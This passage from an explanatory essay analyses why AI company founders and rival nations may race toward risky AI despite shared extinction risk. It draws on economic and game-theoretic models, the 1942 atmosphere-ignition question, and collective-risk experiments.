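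Because nobody knows the true numbers, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each of the following at random with equal chances across its range:

- the risk of extinction without any spending, from 0% to 2%
- the share of that risk that money can remove at all, from none to all of it
- the part of the removable share that a full year's GDP would eliminate, from 0% to 99%
- the value of a life, from $5 million to $15 million
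- the time until the danger arrives, from 5 to 20 years

He held γ at 2 and discounted the future at 1% a year. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year until the danger arrived. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. At his baseline values, which include a 1% risk and ten years until the danger arrives, the best level was 15.8%. Adding a future population as large as the present one, with each life worth twice as much, raised the average across the simulations to 18.4%.

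Jones's estimate is weakest on the effect of spending. He has no data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and his range runs from none of it to nearly all of it. So the 8.1% figure is better evidence that small budgets are hard to defend than that 8.1% is the right budget. His conclusion about companies depends less on these numbers. He writes that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and he asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

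Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the economy is growing at 30% a year, so consumption would return to its original level in about seven years.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction will be less willing to invest in preventing it, because people who think humanity may not last see less point in anything whose benefits come late. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, there is a 74% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit thirty years away. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 4%.

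They allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would actually lower the risk, which presumably includes anyone who pays for safety research, so the exception is large. But part of the paradox remains. If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant at M, humanity can expect to last 1/M years. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% adds fifty years to that expectation, while cutting it from 10% to 9% adds about one. A founder who believes that humanity is in great danger from other sources therefore has less to gain from making one system safer.

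### When would the founder's choice be right for everyone?

Barnett's best reply to Grace is that founders also ignore most of the good they do. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) bases its case for going faster on what AI could bring to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. A company can charge for only part of these benefits. A founder who ignores eight billion possible deaths also ignores the possible gains to those same people, and the two omissions might cancel.

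Let S be what everyone together would gain from the risky step, and V the value of everyone's lives. The break-even risk for everyone is S/(S + V). The founder's break-even risk is no higher than that if

G / v ≤ S / V

In the example, G/v is 5%, so everyone else would have to gain, on average, at least 5% of the value of their lives. That is $500,000 each at $10 million a life, or two extra years for someone with forty left. An AI that cured cancer and heart disease might well provide that much. So if the choice is between building advanced AI and never building it, Barnett may be right. A very rich founder with a γ of 2 who cared only about money would even be too cautious for the public's good, because poorer people would gain much more from growth.

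But a founder is usually choosing whether to release a system now or after more testing, so S is only the value of getting the benefits sooner. If another company would have delivered them at about the same time, S is close to zero. G can still be large, because the founder may win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. In that case Barnett's condition fails, even if the technology is very beneficial.

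The comparison is closer where haste does bring the benefits forward. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay helps people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, the extra year of work would have to remove about a seventh of it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, removing a seventieth would be enough. Barnett and his critics could agree on the formula and still disagree about how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and there is little evidence on either.

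Counting future people makes Barnett's condition much harder to meet. Most of them would benefit from AI whether it arrived this decade or next, but none would exist after an extinction, so they add a great deal to V and very little to S. Jones does find that a planner who discounts the future very little would accept risks above 90% for an AI that halves death rates and makes consumption infinite. But that result assumes that a society that turns down the AI keeps its higher death rate forever, and Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Barnett rejects the argument from the distant future, so this objection won't persuade him, but anyone who gives future people much weight should expect founders to go too fast.

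Leigh disagrees with Barnett about who gets the gains. In his lecture for the Australian Treasury, he says that firms and states capture much of the upside of dangerous technologies but bear only a fraction of the downside. Companies therefore invest too much in more capable systems and too little in safeguards, whose benefits go partly to rivals and to people not yet born. He is clearly right about the downside, but whether he is right about the upside depends on the product. Patients would probably keep most of the value of a cheap cure, while a company that hurries to overtake a rival by a few weeks keeps most of the gains from hurrying.

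Barnett adds that some incentives make progress too slow. Officials who impose export controls or tariffs may get political credit for them, while the whole world bears the losses from slower progress. These measures could offset some of the founders' haste, but they would slow the most dangerous projects by the right amount only by luck.

The founder must also estimate p correctly. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 4.8% and believes the true figure is 1% will go ahead even if it is really 10%. Barnett considers this an ordinary factual disagreement, and thinks most people who want to build AI quickly expect less danger or more benefit than their critics do. If they underestimate the danger, their fear of death won't stop them. Barnett also concedes that a small lead can decide whether a company makes enormous profits or goes bankrupt. Carl Shulman, his opponent in the debate, thinks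 this will push even worried founders to take more risk than they would without competitors.

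## Does the threat of shared extinction keep rivals from racing?

Carl Shulman thinks founders' fear of death restrains them much less once they have rivals. In his debate with Barnett, he argued that a company with competitors weighs only what it adds to the risk its competitors already impose, because its leaders would also die if someone else's system killed everyone. Even a small lead is worth so much that each small addition to the risk looks worth making, and the next company then starts from a higher level of risk.

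Suppose two founders each value staying alive with their present fortune at $100 billion. The first takes a step that has a 4% chance of killing everyone and wins $5 billion of business from the second. By the break-even formula, the first founder would have accepted a risk of up to 4.8%. The second founder, now at $95 billion, would accept up to 5% to win the business back, and takes an equally dangerous step. If they survive five such rounds, both founders have what they started with, but they have run about a 34% risk of killing everyone, which neither would have accepted for no gain.

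The example works only if both founders look just one step ahead, because a founder who foresaw the retaliation would know that the $5 billion wouldn't last. But the risk that rivals have already created gives neither founder a reason to stop. If other companies' systems have a 20% chance of killing everyone, a founder has an 80% chance of surviving them whether or not they take the extra step. The 80% multiplies both sides of the comparison, so the most added risk a founder would accept is still 4.8%.

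Shulman expects the total risk to start high because companies that see little danger take large risks even without pressure from rivals. He also thinks most company leaders who expect to build AI far beyond human ability would want a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors.

### Why the cost of extinction can cancel

In a model by the finance researcher David Tan, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026). Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The players could be companies, but Tan mostly treats them as the United States and China. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

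Let V be the value of AGI if it works safely, I the cost of deploying it, and k the follower's share of the value. Let p be the chance that the AI turns out to be unsafe and ruins both players, and D what each of them loses if it does. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − k) · (1 − p) · V − p · D − I

follower: k · (1 − p) · V − p · D

A player who expects the other to deploy at any moment compares these two lines. The term p · D appears in both, since the follower dies in the leader's catastrophe too, so it cancels when one line is subtracted from the other. Leading is better than following whenever

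V > I / [(1 − 2k) · (1 − p)]

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain D, so it stays the same however large the loss from extinction is. The result also holds with more than two players, because the same term appears in every player's payoff.

Tan compares this threshold with two others. A player choosing between deploying and nobody deploying would deploy only above the survival threshold, where the leader's payoff becomes positive. A planner who cared about both players equally would wait for the social threshold, where the sum of their payoffs becomes positive. The table gives all three thresholds for I = 1, D = 100, a 90% chance that the AI is safe, and no prize for second place.

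| Threshold | Formula when k = 0 | Value of V |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / (1 − p) | 1.1 |
| Survival | (I + p · D) / (1 − p) | 12.2 |
| Social | (I + 2 · p · D) / (1 − p) | 23.3 |

If V is 5, the leader expects 4.5 from the prize, minus 10 for the risk of ruin and 1 for the investment, for a total of −6.5. The follower expects −10. Both would be better off if neither built AGI, which would leave them at zero, but each would rather lead than follow, so they race. Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 widens it, because the survival threshold rises to 112 while the preemption threshold stays at 1.1.

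The planner counts 2D because each of the two players loses D in the catastrophe. The leader counts only its own D even when it weighs the risk correctly, so a player who waited for the survival threshold would still deploy earlier than is best for the two of them together. This is the externality from the previous section, with only two people affected. If the players are founders rather than whole countries, 2D leaves out everyone else's losses.

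In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that decides against a first strike can expect peace to continue, as long as its enemy fears retaliation. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about zero instead of −10, and the threshold for striking is (I + p · D) / (1 − p). With the same numbers, this threshold is 12.2, equal to the survival threshold, and it rises with D. The threat of mutual destruction deters a country that can avoid destruction by waiting, but waiting doesn't avoid it in Tan's race.

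The term cancels exactly only if both players are equally dangerous. Suppose a company puts its own risk of ruin at 10% and its rival's at 11%. Following then raises its expected loss by 1% of D, which is 1. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deploying, so the company would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the more such a company dreads extinction, the stronger its incentive to deploy first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest.

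By the same arithmetic, a company has more reason not to race if it thinks it is more dangerous than its rival. If it puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 5%, its threshold rises from 1.1 to 6.7. This may not help much in practice, since few companies think of themselves that way.

Damages would be a loss for the leader alone, so they wouldn't cancel out, but nobody could collect them after an extinction under any liability rule. Tan therefore proposes making the leader post collateral in advance. Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by itself.

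### How afraid of dying would the players have to be?

Tan's players choose only whether to deploy. The economist Mattias Polborn, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), lets each player choose how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, which helps the player win, but also more likely to kill everyone. The risk of extinction depends only on the player with the loosest restraints.

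Polborn assigns each player a value of −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without winning, and w for surviving and winning. So every player bears the full loss of its own life. If w is 0.1, winning is worth a tenth as much as staying alive, and a player would accept at most a 9% chance of death to turn certain defeat into certain victory. These players are more cautious than the founder in the previous section, who might accept 30% or more with a long life to gain.

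A contest parameter, α, sets how much a looser technology helps. If one of two players is 10% looser than the other, its chance of winning is 57% when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone. In the safest equilibrium with N players, the chance of catastrophe is

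1 / [1 + N² / (N − 1) · (1 + w/N) / (α · w)]

as long as the technology can be that dangerous. With w at 0.1, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two players who would refuse a 10% risk of death for certain victory end up running a 41.7% risk for an even chance of it, because they get there by small steps, much as Shulman described. Suppose α is 30 and both players have restraints that allow a 10% risk. If one player loosens its restraints by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 7.5 percentage points, which adds nearly 0.007 to its expected payoff on Polborn's scale. The risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which lowers the payoff by about 0.001. So it loosens them, and its rival does the same, which removes the advantage but leaves the added risk. They stop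 at 41.7% because the loss from another small step would then equal the gain. Each has an expected payoff of −0.39 there, compared with 0.05 if both had kept the risk at zero.

The most reckless player sets the level of risk for everyone. A player with tighter restraints than its rival gives up some of its chance of winning and gets no safety in return, because the rival's looser technology determines the risk. It therefore loosens its restraints to match, and a careful founder's fear of death does nothing to reduce the risk. If two players both valued winning only a hundredth as much as survival, the risk with α at 3 would be 0.7%. If one of them instead valued winning a tenth as much as survival, the risk would be 6.7% for both.

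In this model, the risk is highest with two players. A single developer wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to take any risk. With ten players, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, so the 1% step raises a player's chance of winning by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for two players. But a player's own death is just as bad for it as before, however many others die too. Polborn proves that the risk falls with each additional player beyond the second, as long as nobody values winning more than survival.

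These are also the most optimistic figures the model allows. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player who holds back when everyone else has dropped all restraint doesn't lower anyone's risk. Polborn thinks the players would probably reach the safest equilibrium, as they would if they chose in turn and could see each other's choices.

### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

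In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model and reverse Polborn's earlier result about the number of players. Firms in this model must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

They also find a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but firms race for it anyway. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that firms race despite the expected loss "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out is still exposed to the catastrophe and gives up its chance of the prize. Tan's players are in the same position when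 V is 5.

The economist Li Gan also finds that more competitors raise the risk of catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs own, and the dangers from different labs add up. Gan sets the model so that three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With everything else unchanged, the risk would be 53% with two labs and 81% with four.

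The disagreement is mostly about where the danger comes from. In Polborn's first model, a tenth player adds no danger unless it is less careful than the other nine, and restraint takes no resources. Both assumptions seem doubtful for AI companies. Each new developer adds another place where something can go wrong, and safety research needs chips and staff that could otherwise speed up progress. So the result that additional rivals reduce the risk is less convincing than the result that fear of death fails to restrain the first two rivals.

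### Models in which restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger.

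With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%, a country can expect the following payoffs:

| | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal pace | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does: 74 instead of 60, or 50 instead of 26. Both countries accelerate and get 50, though they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets only 44, so neither wants to be the first to speed up. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

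c > (0.5 − x) · (A − B)

which is 24 in this example. So the size of the shared catastrophe, which had no effect in Tan's model, decides here whether restraint can last.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose that once either country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round. Let c be 10 again, which is too low to prevent a race in a single round, and let each country earn 5 a round while both show restraint, 4 while both accelerate, and 6 in a round when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the threat of punishment is enough to sustain restraint. If the chance is 50%, the threat is too weak, because a country that breaks the agreement will probably have AGI, or have lost the race, before it suffers much of the punishment. Such an agreement would therefore be weakest when AGI is close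 and the systems are most dangerous.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, applies a similar argument to extinction. Each side either builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pauses. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. If it loses control, both get D (doom), a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one side's expected payoffs if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = −9).

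| Chance of doom if someone builds | This side's choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.4 |
| 5% | Build | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.6 |
| 20% | Build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

At 5%, building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds. The essay calls the second situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will wait for the stag if the other does, but will chase a rabbit if the other has already left. The change happens when the chance of doom is

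W / (W + |D|)

or 10% with these numbers. Above that, two sides who have both paused have no reason to start again. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, 1% is enough. This is the founder's break-even formula, with W as the gain and |D| as the value of staying alive, because a side whose rival has paused faces the same choice as a founder with no rivals.

The essay answers Hunter Ash, an online writer who opposes slowing AI down. Ash argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a country that holds back can't retaliate once its rival has switched on an obedient superintelligence. According to the formula, the threshold reaches 50% only for someone who thinks winning is as good as doom is bad. Such people may exist, like the 60-year-old in the previous section who hoped AI would double their remaining years. But the loss from coming second,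 which worries Ash, doesn't appear in the formula. It affects what a side should do if its rival builds, but not whether to break a pause that the rival is keeping.

The essay adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. That would be at or above the threshold if they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

### Does holding back lower the risk?

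Both models contain Tan's result. In RAND's second column, every payoff includes −c, so a country whose rival is accelerating should accelerate too, however large c is. In the stag hunt, the chance of doom is the same whichever side builds, so a side whose rival is building should also build. The models differ from Tan's only because they allow for a rival who holds back. Tan replies that the RAND report describes the choice before a race starts, while in his race the opponent's acceleration is "the default".

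His own model shows how much depends on this. Let t be the chance that the rival will also hold back if a player does. Holding back then exposes the player to a risk of only (1 − t) · p, and with no prize for second place the threshold for deploying becomes

V = (I + t · p · D) / (1 − p)

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
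| 20% | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 100% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The first row is Tan's race and the last is the nuclear standoff. The first row is the only one where the harm from extinction, D, has no effect on the threshold. In every other row, a tenfold increase in D raises the threshold several times, so fear of extinction can restrain a player even if there is only a small chance that the rival will hold back. A delay would have the same effect. If the rival needs another year and uses it to cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the threshold is again 3.3 for D = 100. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but he compares leading and following at the same moment, so his follower never benefits from a later launch.

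People who favor racing generally expect the case in the first row. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI strategy and thinks any treaty would be unstable because either side could break it and race ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a country can raise t by slowing down.

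The effect of a pause also depends on which firm pauses, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely as that gap widens. A pause by the leading firm therefore makes both firms safer, at least until the other catches up, while a pause by the second firm has no effect on the current danger.

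Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g) · (α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because the growth they would give up is worth more than the safety. If it is above (1 − g) · α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader whose progress is level with safety research does better by slowing to the speed of that research for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Between the two values, both racing and restraint are stable.

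In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader starts level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will never slow down, the leader loses about 1.5% of its expected profits by moving only as fast as safety research until the rival catches up, and then racing again. If the rival would respond with restraint, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety and higher profits for both. So the leader's decision depends almost entirely on what it expects the rival to do next, and if it wrongly expects restraint, it loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

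This contradicts the strongest version of Tan's claim, since a great enough danger slows these firms down. Their situation also seems closer to that of AI companies for most of the race, when companies release new systems every few months, see roughly what the others have achieved, and can change their plans. Tan's model fits better at the very end, if one last deployment decides the outcome.

When several labs compete, one lab can lower the risk by slowing down and still leave itself worse off. In Gan's model, each of three labs contributes a third of the danger. If one slowed to the pace best for all three together while the other two kept racing, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. The slower lab's chance of winning the market would fall from a third to about 1%, and by Gan's payoff formula it would end up roughly 30% worse off than if it had kept racing. If all three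 slowed down, the risk would be 6% and each lab would be more than three times as well off as in the race. The 75% starting point is an assumption, and Gan finds that the other two labs would slow down a little in response to the first, reducing the risk somewhat further. Even so, rivals who all fear the same catastrophe, and could all reduce the risk, might each decide to keep racing.

Gan separates two reasons for the extra risk. A lab that speeds up endangers the other labs' property along with its own, and it reduces their chance of winning. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk and the danger to the other labs for the rest, averaged over the two orders in which these effects can be removed. Both effects would disappear if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Concern for their own survival would then lead the labs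 to slow to the common pace without any agreement. But real companies publish late, keep much of their work private, and have foreign competitors who read what they publish.

Secrecy also makes agreements harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's systems only after a delay, so a firm that moves faster than the common pace can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, though at high levels it survives a delay of any length. Abraham and colleagues likewise think restraint between countries requires a way for each to check what the other is doing, and the stag-hunt essay describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

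Barnett once argued that if AI companies felt trapped in a race and would rather all slow down together, they would be lobbying for slower progress everywhere while going as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying. Later evidence counts against him. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea.

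Supporting government limits in public costs companies less than lobbying, and some critics suspect that the limits would mainly protect the leading companies. Even sincere support wouldn't show that the companies would keep to a slower pace on their own, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want a rule that binds everyone. The agreement they have signed so far is weaker. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so each company gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, if the audits led every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4%.

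## How have people acted when the danger included themselves?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of American physicists had to ask whether the weapon they were designing might kill everyone, themselves included. They believed German scientists were working on the same weapon, which makes this the closest historical case to the race that AI companies describe.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

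The group had met in Berkeley to discuss whether the heat of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, could make light atoms fuse and release still more energy. Edward Teller asked what that heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium, and the energy released might heat the surrounding nitrogen enough to fuse too, spreading the reaction around the planet. The same might happen to the hydrogen in seawater. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a memoir passage that Polborn quotes, Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

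Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, since their electric charges push them apart. He told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he found it "incredibly unlikely." A fire would spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, so Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a fuller calculation. Electrons in the hot air quickly turn energy into radiation, and because air is transparent to that radiation, most of it escapes without heating the next layer. The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses more easily than anyone thought likely, and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

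The scientists wrote up their reasoning in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, isn't sure that they had used exactly the same reasoning before the test, and points out that the report ends by calling further work "highly desirable." Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

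The best-known estimate of the risk is also the least reliable. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints Bethe's reply that there was never any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that much of what Buck quotes from Compton repeats his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Polborn calls the exact bound "pure fantasy," since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In a passage quoted by the disarmament campaigners of CND Salisbury (2025), the philosopher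 Toby Ord attributes to Compton a stricter rule with no numerical threshold, that the bombs "must never be made" without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

Suppose Buck was right that Compton's limit was a three-in-a-million risk. Someone who values their own life at $10 million and cares about nobody else would accept that risk of death for $30, so fear for oneself can't explain a limit that low. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the same risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and Compton must have cared about those to set the limit there.

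### Why the work went on

The physicists went ahead mainly because they became convinced that the air wouldn't burn, but fear of a German bomb also gave them a reason not to wait for better data. Otto Frisch, whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls started the British program, later explained that some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Ord (2022) points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could also have burned the atmosphere. Giving up the American bomb would then not have removed the danger, much as holding back doesn't protect the players in Tan's race.

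The Germans never came close to a working bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail. Ord still thinks racing them was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

There is little evidence that fear of a burning planet stopped the Germans from pursuing an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was "not delighted" by the possibility, and Polborn treats this as one reason they didn't. But according to Nautilus, the German scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

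The Americans checked the danger in secret, so no outsider reviewed their calculations. The scientists also had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. Ord compares this check with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos expected that hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere.

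When the Trinity flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the air had caught fire. Enrico Fermi had taken joke bets before the test on whether that would happen. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind. The following year, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected to an underwater test, writing that the argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Wellerstein thinks Bridgman worried more about a public backlash against science than about the end of the world, and finds no sign that the letter changed the plans.

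Fear of extinction therefore led these scientists to take a strange idea seriously and put some of their best people on it. But they concluded that the risk was zero or close to it, so they never had to decide whether to continue despite a risk they believed was real.

### Experiments with shared losses

Researchers have recreated that decision in the laboratory, with money in place of lives. In the best-known experiment, published by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, players in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. A later paper, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% version as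 a baseline for studying players with unequal savings.

A player who paid €2 a round ended with a safe €20 if the others did the same. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk of losing their money, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So only the 90% version gave groups a clear financial reason to pay. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached the target, and the news agency IPS reported that they barely made it. Some players stopped paying and hoped that others would make up the difference, although they stood to lose their own money too.

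Milinski's players knew how much they had to pay. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that players cooperate less when they don't know this, and in a later experiment they measured how much uncertainty it takes to reduce cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the later experiment's design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players had €20 in savings and another €11 for buying chips, up to ten at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost €15.

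Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group has bought the 100 cheap chips. One more chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.15 to its buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the ten players together. The table gives the chip's value to the buyer for each range that Barrett and Dannenberg tried, and the share of groups that avoided the loss.

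| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Buying more chips was worthwhile for the group in every row, but groups succeeded only in the two rows where a selfish player also had reason to buy one. AI developers are closer to the bottom row, because nobody knows how capable a system must be to kill everyone, and one company's caution may reduce the risk only slightly.

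Hurlstone and colleagues ran a version of Milinski's game with 240 people, in which groups that fell short lost 90% of their remaining money. When the target was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups paid in at least $120, the average target. The success rate with a known target was well above Milinski's, possibly because players could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that very simple messages between players helped.

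Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, since 40% of groups paid in $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the share to 70%, but there were only ten groups in each version, so the difference could be chance. The groups given the narrower range could have guaranteed everyone's safety if each player had paid $22, but only 20% of them paid in enough to do so.

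Players in these experiments could lose only small sums, and people who gamble with €20 might not gamble with their lives. Safety was also expensive: Milinski's players had to give up half their money to protect the other half, whereas the founder in the earlier example would forgo only $5 billion to protect a life valued at $100 billion. People in mortal danger might therefore be more careful than these players. But other conditions in the experiments may have made cooperation easier. The players had no rivals who would win a prize if they held back, they could see what everyone had paid, and the experimenter had told them the danger was real. The experiments are good evidence that some people will leave it to others to prevent a loss they would share, but they don't show how many would do so if the loss were death.

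### What AI leaders say about the danger

AI leaders have to make their own estimates of the odds of catastrophe, and some of these are high. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. *If Anyone Builds It* collects such statements to argue that the work should stop. It contrasts them with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.

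The low end of Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The comparison is rough because Amodei was talking about a whole technology and catastrophes that some people might survive, while Compton was judging whether a bomb would end all life.

Leaders say much less about their own deaths, though Elon Musk is an exception. In June 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he'd "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and also said that it would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

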